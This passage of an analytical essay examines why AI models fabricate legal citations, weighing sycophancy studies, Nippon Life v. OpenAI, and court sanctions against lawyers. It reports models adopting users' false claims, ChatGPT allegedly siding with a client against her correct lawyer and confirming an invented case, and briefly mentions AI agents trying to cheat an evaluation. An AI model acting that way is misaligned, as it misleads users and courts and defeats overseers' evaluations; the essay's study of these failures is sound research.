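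Such additions seem to have been fairly uncommon in the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 93% for making only claims that the conversation supported, while Grok-4.1-Fast scored 74%. The best models' main problem was accepting the client's statements too readily.

Sycophancy could explain that, but so could weak legal skills, since a model that can't come up with a better theory would also repeat the client's. Models that gathered information well also tended to reason well, with a correlation of 0.94, so general ability probably explains much of the difference between models. Clients who challenged the lawyer lowered scores much less than clients who were deferential or reluctant to talk. If sycophancy were the main problem, one might expect the challenging clients to lower scores the most.

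Each case also had only one client. If the same model had interviewed the employer in the pay dispute, it might have adopted the employer's theory, which would be good evidence of sycophancy. Or it might have told the employer too that the wages were underpaid, which would mean it had simply misread the law.

### False text that looks official

A model can also defer to a document. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions, written with the help of language models, about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its scope. The models answered from memory, then with the genuine legal texts, and then with versions in which details such as dates, exceptions or the relationship between two laws had been changed. The altered texts pointed towards a wrong answer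 without stating it, and the prompt allowed the models to disregard text that seemed misleading.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The last column comes from a parallel test with altered medical texts.

| Model | EU law, from memory | Genuine texts | Altered texts | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |
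| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered texts misled most of the models. GPT-OSS 120B answered at least 49% of the questions correctly from memory but incorrectly when given the altered texts, so a lack of knowledge can't explain those errors.

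Molfetta and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that models are especially vulnerable in law and that larger models are more vulnerable. Four of the seven models did worse with altered medical texts than with altered legal ones. Llama-3.1 8B resisted the false legal texts best, but it also gained least from the genuine ones, so it may just have relied less on both.

Despite the title, none of this is sycophancy in the sense used here, because the person asking has no side and the wrong answer doesn't please anyone. Trusting a document that looks like a regulation is often reasonable, particularly for a model that can't look up the official version. The experiment is more relevant to cases where a false authority is already in the conversation. A lawyer who pastes in an opponent's brief containing an invented case, as could easily have happened in *Withers*, may get an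 answer that treats the case as law.

### Is the model trying to please?

Shapira and colleagues argue that deference to users and deference to documents have much in common. A useful model has to change its answer when it receives new information. They describe a sycophantic answer as a failure of this general process, in which the model gives the user's unsupported claim too much weight.

One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on factual questions they had already answered correctly, adding a claim that a particular wrong answer was right and varying who made the claim. The models often adopted the wrong answer regardless of who made the claim, but an apparently credible expert or reference work swayed them far more than the user did. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed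 their answers sided with the source more often than with the user.

To separate agreement from approval-seeking, Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in another that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers about equally in both conditions.

This is some evidence against the idea that the models tailor their answers to an audience, but weaker evidence about where the tendency comes from. In both conditions the prompt told the model that only factual correctness counted, which may have reduced any incentive to please. A model that learned to agree because raters liked agreement could also keep doing so when no rater is present. Still, an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

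Wang and colleagues' experiment gives the updating account some unexpected support. Two of their seven models, OPT and Pythia, are base models without preference training. All seven followed the user's wrong answer at least 46.6% of the time, so preference training can't be the only cause of agreement. The researchers also tracked which answer Llama-3.1 8B favoured at each stage of processing. When the user had stated an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. This looks more like the user persuading the model than the model knowing the correct answer and flattering the user.

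The updating account also affects the remedy, because a model that resists users' suggestions may simply resist correction from any source. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, even though half of the suggestions corrected a mistake the model had made. A lawyer who tells a model that a higher court has overruled a case it relied on would want it to accept the correction.

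Shapira and colleagues traced this link to specific weights in two small models. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

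The argument suggests that a model might invent cases because it takes the user's wording as evidence, rather than to please the user. A lawyer who writes "show me more cases" implies that more cases exist, and a model that believes this may become more inclined to produce one. However, Shapira and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so they didn't test whether implying that a case exists makes a model invent it.

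Their argument is more about why the models changed their answers than about whether this was misalignment. In the experiment, the models had already answered the neutral question correctly, so they were capable of giving the right answer. Under the test of misalignment, it makes no difference whether they abandoned that answer to win approval or because they gave the user's word too much weight.

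### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over Graciela Dela Torre's exchanges with ChatGPT. The lawsuit is partly about whether ChatGPT encouraged her mistaken view of her case. The following account is the insurer's allegation.

Dela Torre had sued Nippon Life over disability benefits and settled in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer replied that she had given up the right. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which the court denied in February 2025. She then filed 21 more motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that lawsuit. In a second lawsuit, she filed 44 motions and similar papers and 14 requests for the court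 to accept certain facts without proof. According to Nippon Life, she wrote all of these with ChatGPT.

The complaint identifies one fabricated citation. Dela Torre cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, 944 F. Supp. 2d 602, as a case in which a court refused to enforce an arbitration clause, but the cited page is part of a decision about unpaid overtime. The name probably came from a real case, since the Illinois Supreme Court decided a *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* about arbitration in 2011.

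Nippon Life also reports that when someone asked ChatGPT whether it was familiar with the case, it answered yes and gave a summary with the same false reference. If someone on the insurer's side asked, as seems likely, that person would have preferred to hear that the case didn't exist. ChatGPT had no obvious way to detect this preference, so the exchange isn't a fair test of sycophancy, but it shows that a chatbot can confirm a false citation to someone who doesn't want to rely on it.

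The gaslighting exchange, if it happened as described, is a better example of sycophancy. The lawyer was right that the case was closed, and ChatGPT sided with the client who didn't want to believe him. But the complaint paraphrases the exchange without quoting it, and the wording matters because a lawyer's letter can be correct about the law and still be dismissive in tone. Even if ChatGPT clearly flattered the client, that wouldn't explain *Carr*, because Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that validating someone's feelings and accepting their false factual claims depend on the same mechanism.

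OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that the complaint should be directed at individuals who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company as saying that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. OpenAI also said in its filing that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". If this were literally true, every invented case would be the result of a capability limit. That claim is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o fabricated far fewer citations than GPT-3.5.

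Much of the dispute concerns intention, because some of Nippon Life's claims require it. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), OpenAI argues that a system that predicts words can't have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon Life answers that the relevant intent is OpenAI's own, expressed in how it trained the model. The insurer also points to a security incident in which, by OpenAI's account, its AI agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and tried to cheat an evaluation. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026.

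A ruling on a motion to dismiss may not reveal much about ChatGPT's behaviour, because the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The conversation logs would become important only if the case continued.

### Asking for both sides

None of these experiments compares how often a model invents cases for users with opposite interests. A first test could add a landlord to the earlier example, in which a neutral student and a tenant ask the same question. Some questions should be ones on which only one side has any legal authority, because a model with no real case to cite for the other side must either abstain or invent one.

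A test of whether inventions follow what the user wants would need to keep the requested cases the same and change who wants them. Comparing the two sides' own requests wouldn't be enough. If many decisions favour landlords on some point and none favour tenants, a model might invent more cases for tenants only because it has no real ones to give them.

The question in *Mata*, for example, could come from a law student, the passenger's lawyer or the airline's lawyer, each asking for decisions in which bankruptcy paused the Montreal Convention's deadline. The passenger's lawyer needs such decisions to save the claim. The airline's lawyer wants to know what the other side might cite and hopes to find nothing. If no such decision exists, the right answer to all three is "I found none".

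A further version would ask whether any court has ever decided this, and request a citation if so. This removes the suggestion that such cases exist. The explanations then predict different changes in the rate of invention:

| Explanation | Passenger's lawyer asks instead of airline's | The request no longer implies that cases exist |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | No change | Little change |
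| Sycophancy | More inventions | The gap between the two lawyers remains |
| Updating on the request | Little change | Fewer inventions for everyone |

The prompts would need to match in length and tone, and someone would have to check every citation in Westlaw or Lexis. Telling a 20% invention rate from a 30% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 300 requests per version. The 92 prompts that Liu and colleagues reconstructed from real filings would be a good start, though each presents only one side and would need rewriting for the other.

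If the model invented more cases for the passenger's lawyer than for the airline's, neither a lack of legal knowledge nor lawyers' filing habits could explain the difference. Equal rates would be evidence against sycophancy, but the model might still have had low confidence in the cases it gave both lawyers.

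## How much of the failure belongs to users, firms and vendors?

A judge can decide whether to punish a lawyer for citing an invented case without these experiments, because the lawyer signed the brief and could have looked the case up first. Many judges and lawyers therefore treat fabricated citations as failures of professional care and consider the chatbot's behaviour irrelevant. Whittaker, in *Professional conduct and AI*, argues that commentators on the leading English judgment should focus on the people who use AI. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, compares a lawyer who uses a chatbot to a senior partner who delegates to a junior colleague and should always review the work.

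### The duty to check

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers New York held that, at a minimum, Rule 11's reasonable inquiry requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite and so confirm that they exist. Calvert reports that the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in April 2026 that lawyers have the same duty to verify whatever tools they use.

Courts have practical reasons for punishing the filer without asking what the tool did. The filer vouched for the citations and was the last person who could stop a false one before it wasted anyone else's time. The chatbot's developer is rarely a party to the lawsuit. Working out why a model invented a case would require logs and expert evidence, and the answer wouldn't change what the filer should have done.

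In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a case in the High Court of Justice, nobody established that AI was involved. Frederick Ayinde had taken the council to court for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his case. Sarah Forey, then a trainee barrister, drafted his claim and cited five cases that do not exist. One of them, *El Gendi*, had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. When the council's lawyers asked about the cases, Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the errors as cosmetic.

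The first judge, Ritchie, could not determine whether Forey had used AI. He still found that she had included the fabricated cases without caring whether they existed, and ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each. Forey denied using AI for research, but later said she might have relied on AI-generated summaries in her search results without realising what they were. She had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so she couldn't show where the fabricated ones came from.

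The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. It also required managing partners and heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise) to take practical measures to make sure their colleagues comply, and courts may ask in future cases whether they did. Professional bodies had been publishing warnings since 2023, but the court considered guidance insufficient on its own, as Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reported.

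English penalties range from public criticism, which the court said would rarely be enough, to life imprisonment for perverting the course of justice in the most extreme cases of deliberate deception. Contempt of court carries up to two years in prison, but negligence is not enough to prove it. The lawyer must have known the material was false or had no honest belief that it was true. Judges therefore have to decide whether the lawyer made an honest error, lied or was indifferent to the truth, which is much the same question researchers ask about the model. In a case heard alongside Ayinde's, a solicitor had relied on research that his own client had done with AI, according to Stephenson Harwood's *Law and error*. The court referred him to his regulator but started no contempt proceedings in either case.

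Florida has since adopted a stricter rule. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), in force since 15 June, everyone who signs a court filing, including people without a lawyer, represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. An older part of the rule, on whether a filing has good grounds, covers only what signers know and believe. The new clause doesn't have this limit, so a signer who sincerely trusted a chatbot's fabricated citation has still made a false representation.

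The Florida court also barred local courts from requiring filers to disclose their use of AI, as several had begun to do. A uniform rule is simpler for filers, but the ban removes a source of information about how often AI was involved.

### What lawyers say went wrong

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* (September 2025) collects explanations from court records across the United States. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants. An Indiana lawyer with three days to file a brief had a paralegal draft it and did not review it carefully. A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free, with little experience of appeals, hired a freelance paralegal and never looked at the cases in the draft. A Texas lawyer said a law clerk had used AI without his knowledge.

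These accounts come from people facing punishment, who have a reason to blame an assistant or a deadline rather than admit they didn't bother to check. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes an Arizona case, *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*, in which the lawyers claimed that a clerk had filed an earlier version of their brief by mistake. The judge called this a "blame game" and ordered them and their firms to pay the legal fees the other side had incurred in exposing the fabrications.

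Delegation can cause these failures even when it is a poor excuse for them. If one person uses the chatbot and another signs, the signer may not know that the draft needs unusual scrutiny. In *Lacey*, the lawyer who prepared the outline did not tell his colleagues that he had used AI. A Delaware magistrate judge made some allowance for delegation, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct, but the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, sparing the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

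Other lawyers said they did not know that chatbots invent cases. One of them, in New York, said he had used "Westlaw supported by Google Co-Pilot". Copilot is a Microsoft product, so he may also not have known which tool he was using. Ignorance was a fairly believable excuse in early 2023 but has become less believable since. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit pointed to years of news stories, training courses and warnings from judges.

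Trust in an established legal brand is harder to dismiss. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with Westlaw Precision, without understanding that it included AI-assisted research. A lawyer in Washington, DC, had used Westlaw for twenty years before switching to Lexis and its AI product, Protégé. He had never had a problem with it and admitted ignoring Lexis's warning to double-check citations. Both knew they needed a reliable source and thought they were using one. But the Washington lawyer's account doesn't establish that Protégé was at fault, because he also ran the brief through two AI editing tools.

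### Warnings and training that failed

Steven Feldman could not claim ignorance for long. He represented Affable Avenue, a company accused of selling stolen toys and infringing a trademark, and he kept filing false citations. Because of those filings, Judge Failla entered a default judgment against the company in February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, so it lost without a decision on the merits.

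Feldman's first brief, in June 2025, cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, sent him a list of errors. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected draft, and MacMull refused. When Judge Failla ordered an explanation, Feldman's response attributed a quotation to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from an article about *Mata*. She warned him again in July. Three weeks later he submitted a proposed brief that cited another nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*.

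Feldman told the court that he had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review, and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the software had introduced the errors. Failla did not believe this and concluded that he had used AI to produce the citations and never verified them. The real *Himmelstein* decision dealt with the relevant New York law, and Feldman had cited it correctly earlier in the lawsuit. An AI tool given those earlier filings could have copied the citation, but the opinion doesn't establish what he gave it.

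The penalty fell on Affable because American courts bind clients to what their lawyers do. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company's remedy would be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

Feldman may simply have been unusually careless, but Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's most prestigious firms, made such errors despite having an elaborate system for preventing them. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency Please Don't Sanction Us For All These* (2026) points out that the firm also advises OpenAI on the safe and ethical deployment of AI. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in a bankruptcy case, and the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed them.

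Andrew Dietderich, a partner, explained the firm's safeguards to the judge in Sullivan & Cromwell's *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026). Lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI. In the training, they are told to "trust nothing and verify everything", and under the office manual they must check every citation independently. The lawyers did not follow the policy in this case, and a separate review of the citations missed the errors.

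This incident shows that training, a written policy and a second review can all fail on the same document. One incident does not show that large firms are as prone to filing fabricated citations as small ones, and Pfefferkorn found very few large firms among those caught. Hurry may have contributed, since this was an emergency motion, although Dietderich did not offer that as an excuse.

The letter is less informative about the AI. It includes three pages of corrections to volume numbers, page numbers, quotations and other details, but doesn't separate the AI's errors from human errors or name the tool.

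### Experiments with law students

Unlike court records, which cover only people whose checks failed, experiments can also include people whose checks succeeded. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial in which upper-level law students completed six legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

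Students using Vincent AI, a retrieval tool, did not include more hallucinations in their work than they did without AI. Schwarcz and colleagues do not say the same of o1-preview in their summary of the results, though it deepened the students' legal analysis, and they suggest combining the two approaches. The Vincent AI result is encouraging for retrieval tools. Because the researchers examined finished work, it applies to a person and a tool together, which is what matters to a court.

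The trial is weaker evidence about rare errors. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* reports 137 students. If each completed all six tasks, divided evenly among the three conditions, each condition would have 274 pieces of work. If 1% of unaided work contained invented material, the researchers would expect about three such pieces without AI and five or six with a tool that doubled the rate. That difference could easily arise by chance. The students also knew they were in a study and had no client or court deadline. Clio, which now sells Vincent, uses the trial to argue that AI is accurate enough for legal work.

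A second trial, from April 2026, bears more directly on whether AI makes people rely too much on it. According to Midwest Frontier AI, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz studied about 100 law students. The students combined legal materials into a rule, applied it and revised their analysis. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it, which surprised the researchers. This counts against the simple view that using AI makes people stop thinking. The risks the researchers discuss concern revising with AI. Lawyers in *Noland* and *Green Building Initiative* said false quotations entered their briefs at that stage.

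Neither trial was designed to measure how often a person accepts an invented case. An experimenter could measure this by giving lawyers drafts with planted fake citations and varying the warnings, the brand name and how confident the text sounds. If lawyers checked fewer citations when the draft came from a "hallucination-free" product, the vendor's claim would be part of the cause.

### How a tool can weaken the check

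Fortune (2025) published an argument that the recorded incidents are outliers and that the vast majority of lawyers who use AI do so responsibly. If so, carelessness explains which lawyers get caught, but not why AI tools invent cases, since careful lawyers also receive invented cases and have to remove them.

The test of misalignment does not depend on what happens after the model answers. If a model's invention of a case meets the test, it is misaligned even if the lawyer deletes the case a minute later. A court can hold the filer fully responsible without asking whether the model was misaligned.

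The comparison with a trainee, which both Calvert and the High Court use, is sound as a rule about responsibility but less accurate as a description of the work. A supervisor can ask a trainee for a copy of the case, and a trainee who made one up would risk their career. In *Mata*, the lawyers produced copies of most of the cases, but ChatGPT had written the copies. A trainee is also likely to say which citations came from a quick search and need another look, while a chatbot that writes every citation in the same confident style doesn't show the reviewer which ones to check.

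Checking also becomes less rewarding as tools improve. The table assumes that looking up a case takes five minutes and always exposes any fabrication. The error rates come from the tests described earlier, but the shares checked are invented for illustration.

| Fabricated share of citations | Share the user checks | Fabrications filed per 1,000 citations | Average checking time to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
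| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 90% | 6.6 | 1.3 hours |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 50% | 6.2 | 7 hours |
| 0.2% (2026 models, Thai statutes) | 0% | 2.0 | 42 hours |

In the first two rows, the second model is five times as accurate as the first, but almost as many fabrications reach the court because its users check less. The third model's users check nothing and still file fewer fabrications, so a large enough improvement in accuracy can outweigh complacency. But someone who has to check citations for 42 hours to find one false case will be tempted to stop long before that.

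Vendors' marketing can add to this temptation. LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations implied that lawyers could skip the first step of checking. Thomson Reuters' *Lessons learned from infamous ChatGPT lawyers* promotes "professional-grade AI" to small firms and says it can save a lawyer up to 240 hours a year. It also notes that courts increasingly require verification of every AI-generated citation, which would take up some of those hours. Pfefferkorn accepts that lawyers are ultimately responsible, but argues that a vendor's marketing should not overpower its disclaimers. Many of the lawyers in her sample had not understood that the tools could be wrong.

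Human carelessness and model behaviour usually cause these failures together, since either a careful reader or a model that declined to answer would have kept the fabricated case out of court. No court record establishes how much a particular advertisement contributed, and the Washington lawyer ignored an explicit warning from the company whose product he trusted. The argument against vendors is therefore plausible but largely untested.

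### Who would have to change

If the problem is a lack of professional care, lawyers and courts have to fix it. Firms would have to make someone open every cited case before filing and record that they did. The Texas lawyer now requires his staff to provide a printout with the relevant passage marked, which is harder to fake than a statement that somebody checked. Opposing lawyers also share some responsibility. According to Barago, the Seventh Circuit said in March 2026 that opposing counsel's failure to catch false citations also concerned it, though to a lesser degree. In *Noland*, the fine went to the court and not to the opposing lawyers, who had not noticed the fabrications.

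On the joint-cause view, developers and vendors should also make changes. Their tools could decline to answer more often, mark citations that they have not matched to a document, and show the passage that supports each claim. Their advertising could give measured error rates. In the Nippon Life case, OpenAI argued that complaints belong with the people who misuse ChatGPT. That would be a good answer to a demand that OpenAI pay a careless lawyer's fine, but it is a poor reason not to make the model indicate when it has found nothing.

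The professional-care view is weakest for pro se litigants, who account for most of the recorded American cases. They have no professional training, and many cannot afford Westlaw or Lexis, but Florida's rule requires the same accuracy from them as from lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reported that New York's state judges have avoided large fines for people without lawyers. Leniency is fairer to someone who couldn't check the citations, but it leaves the false ones for others to find. A more honest chatbot would probably help these users more than another warning to lawyers would.

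### Have penalties reduced the problem?

Penalties have not visibly reduced the number of cases. Charlotin's total has grown more than fivefold since September 2025, when 404 Media put it at just over 410. Penalties have risen from $5,000 in *Mata* to the loss of a whole lawsuit in *Flycatcher*. In Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), Carla Wale, who directs the law library at the University of Washington, said she was surprised that people were still filing fabricated citations.

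The rising number of cases is weak evidence that penalties fail, because AI use was growing too. If the number of AI-drafted briefs rose tenfold while penalties halved the share containing a fabrication, the number of cases would still rise fivefold. Penalties may also have contributed to the apparent levelling off in 2026.

Some penalties also have effects that a count of fines leaves out. In May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let T. Michael Morgan of Morgan & Morgan appear in a case, partly because of his role in the false citations in *Wadsworth*. Calvert reports that the judge saw no evidence that Morgan had learned from it. Lawyers with cases in many states have good reason to fear such a refusal, unlike pro se litigants with a single lawsuit.

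Florida's rule could provide a better test because it took effect on a known date, 15 June 2026. Researchers could check random samples of filings from before and after that date, and do the same in a state whose rules did not change. They would need to analyze separately the parts of Florida that already had local AI orders, where the new rule changed less. Counting sanctions instead would be misleading, because a rule that prompts judges to look for false citations could raise the number they report even while fewer people file them.

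## What can court cases show about AI behaviour that laboratory tests cannot?

Sanctions cases provide evidence from real use, some of which would be hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The lawyer in *Mata*, for example, had a real client and a judge to answer to. But the number of sanctions is poor evidence of how often people cite invented cases in court filings, and even poorer evidence of how chatbots behave.

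### Why courts produce such a record

A fabricated citation is unusually easy to prove, because lawyers who disagree about everything else in a lawsuit can agree on whether a decision exists. The filing is usually public, and the other side has a reason to check it. Once someone finds a fabricated case, a judge can order the filer to explain it under oath.

Few professions combine these conditions. Suppose a doctor uses AI software that adds a symptom the patient never mentioned to the notes of an appointment. Only the doctor and the patient could know that the entry is false, the notes are confidential, and no opponent is checking them for mistakes. A doctor who notices the error will probably just correct it. Such errors could be as common as invented court cases, but nobody could compile a public list of them.

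Academic papers are closer to court filings, because anyone can look up a reference, but they have no opposing side. In the audit of 2.5 million papers mentioned earlier, Yin estimated that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to one large preprint site got past its moderators. Among biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the nonexistent references remained in the published version. Opposing lawyers may well do better than moderators and journal editors, but nobody knows what share of invented cases gets past them.

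Lawyers facing punishment can also disclose evidence that researchers would struggle to obtain. The lawyers in *Mata* filed their chat log to show that they had made an honest mistake. Above the Law's *Lawyers Who Used ChatGPT To Dummy Up Cases Throw Themselves* (2023) reports their argument that a judge who raises sanctions on his own initiative must find actual bad faith. A lawyer whose chatbot had warned that the cases might be fake would have much less reason to file the log. The few public logs may therefore make chatbots look worse than they usually are.

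Court cases are probably most useful for revealing failures that nobody thought to test. Before *Concord*, a researcher studying invented references might not have thought to give Claude a link to a real article and ask it to format the citation. Some people who cite invented cases may not have opened a chatbot at all, and an experiment that only sends prompts to chatbots would miss this problem. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about an English prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case and gave an explanation that two High Court judges called "unsatisfactory". The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response generated during an internet search. The trainee barrister in *Ayinde* suggested a similar source for her false cases.

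### What the records leave out

One well-documented case can show that a failure happens, but explaining the failure requires knowing which system was responsible. Most of the American cases that Pfefferkorn studied did not name the tool. Of the 587 entries involving American lawyers in Vaquill's download, 321 list the tool as "Implied" and 145 as "Unidentified".

"Implied" seems to mean that the court inferred AI use from the filing. This happened in *Daghra v. Hinkley*, a July 2026 immigration case in which government lawyers cited *Taylor v. Hott*, but the reference led to a decision about commercial arbitration. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* reports that the judge thought AI had "likely" produced the citation and that the government offered no explanation. The inference is reasonable, but using this case as evidence that AI invents citations would be circular, because the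 invented citation is the only evidence that anyone used AI.

A product name may not show which system produced the errors. In *Fletcher*, the lawyer named two legal research services, Casetext and vLex, among her sources, and the court did not determine which had produced the errors. "ChatGPT" can mean any of several models with very different error rates, and few orders give the version, the settings or the full conversation. Orders often appear months after the filing, so a case decided this autumn may involve a model that its developer has since replaced.

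Courts get most of their information from people facing punishment. According to Vaquill, the lawyer in *People v. Crabill*, a 2023 Colorado case, discovered the fabricated citations before a hearing, did not tell the court and falsely blamed a legal intern. In *Fletcher* and in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a June 2026 case, federal appeals courts wrote that the lawyers might have received lighter penalties if they had been more candid. Such statements should lead more lawyers to admit using AI, though they may also tempt a lawyer who misquoted a case unaided to blame a chatbot.

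Judges rarely need to know what caused fabricated citations, but they occasionally investigate. Troutman Pepper (2024) describes a show-cause order that Judge Cullen issued partly to "understand where the purportedly false references originated".

Court records omit successes, such as when a chatbot answers "I found none" or a lawyer looks up an invented case and deletes it. Every recorded incident involves a system that supplied a citation, so we can't tell from the records how often the same system declined to give one.

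### What a laboratory can measure

*Commit or Abstain?* measured this with 5,314 excerpts from American court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (what the court decided) had been blanked out. The model had to choose the right holding from five options or answer that none applied. For 1,670 of the excerpts, the researcher had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none".

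Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding in 37.8% of those 1,670 excerpts (about 631 errors), and GPT-4o-mini in 85.6% (about 1,430). A court sees only the errors, so it could not tell from these counts whether GPT-4o-mini was less reliable or had more users.

The test also counted how often systems answered "none" when one of the listed holdings was correct. The most cautious system was Jev, which gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It chose a wrong holding in 30.1% of the excerpts where no listed holding was correct, but it also answered "none" in 26.2% of the excerpts where one was. The six text-writing models made that second mistake less than 8% of the time. Jev would look like the best system in court records, because filings don't record the correct answers that a system withheld.

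However, the test listed "none" as an option, which lawyers rarely do when they ask a chatbot for precedents. It also used real holdings, so a wrong choice corresponds to misrepresenting a real case rather than inventing one.

Laboratory experimenters can also do things that court records don't allow, such as giving several models the same prompt, changing one word at a time, or reading a model's internal activity. Even a complete chat log contains only text, so it can't show directly whether the model's internal activity included a signal of doubt.

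### How people without lawyers ask

Laboratory questions often differ from the ones people ask. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that legal benchmarks test models on questions that legal experts have already prepared by putting the facts in a sensible order and removing irrelevant ones. They call the resulting scores an upper bound on performance, and say that the lower bound, how well models answer questions from people representing themselves in court, matters more for access to justice.

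Lou and Shin cite a survey in which chief judges and court clerks described common problems with pro se filings, such as missing facts and important details buried in a long story. Prompts from pro se litigants probably have similar problems. They also cite a study of incomplete prompts in which models silently filled in the missing information 41.1% of the time instead of asking for it. A tenant who doesn't mention which state she lives in could easily get an answer based on another state's law.

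Lou and Shin illustrated the argument by testing three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. In one version, they put a typo in every second, third or fourth word. In another, they added 10 or 30 sentences describing beautiful scenery both before and after the question, and in a third they scattered similar sentences through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed.

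This is weak evidence about real litigants, as Lou and Shin largely acknowledge. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, and the models were already old. Few people make a typo in every second word. Scenery is also easier to ignore than an angry account of a dispute, so the test may understate the problem in that respect. Lou and Shin counted only correct answers, so their results don't show whether the models abstained more often or guessed.

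Most recorded American cases involve pro se litigants, possibly because they use AI more and check its output less. Their prompts may also lead models to invent more cases. Researchers could test this by rewriting the 92 prompts used by Liu and colleagues as a person without a lawyer might have typed them, with the same legal problem and the same missing facts that appear in real filings. If the rewritten prompts produced more invented cases, checking habits could not explain the difference.

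### The example of drug side effects

Drug regulators have long used records with similar weaknesses. In the United States, doctors and patients can voluntarily report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has kept these reports in a system called AEMS since March 2026.

A patient who develops a rash after taking a new drug might have developed it anyway, so a report of the rash does not prove that the drug caused it. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* adds that many events go unreported and that publicity can affect which ones people report. Even so, the FDA says clusters of reports can help identify unknown risks. Researchers can then investigate those risks with a designed study, such as one comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

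The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* reports that the FDA warns users not to rely on AEMS data alone to establish rates, evaluate changes in rates over time or compare products. The same limits apply to Charlotin's database. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", which could be right, but the counts can't establish it. Reed Smith quotes a disclaimer that gives two reasons for drugs, and both apply equally here. Cases may be under-reported, and information is lacking about how often people use each product.

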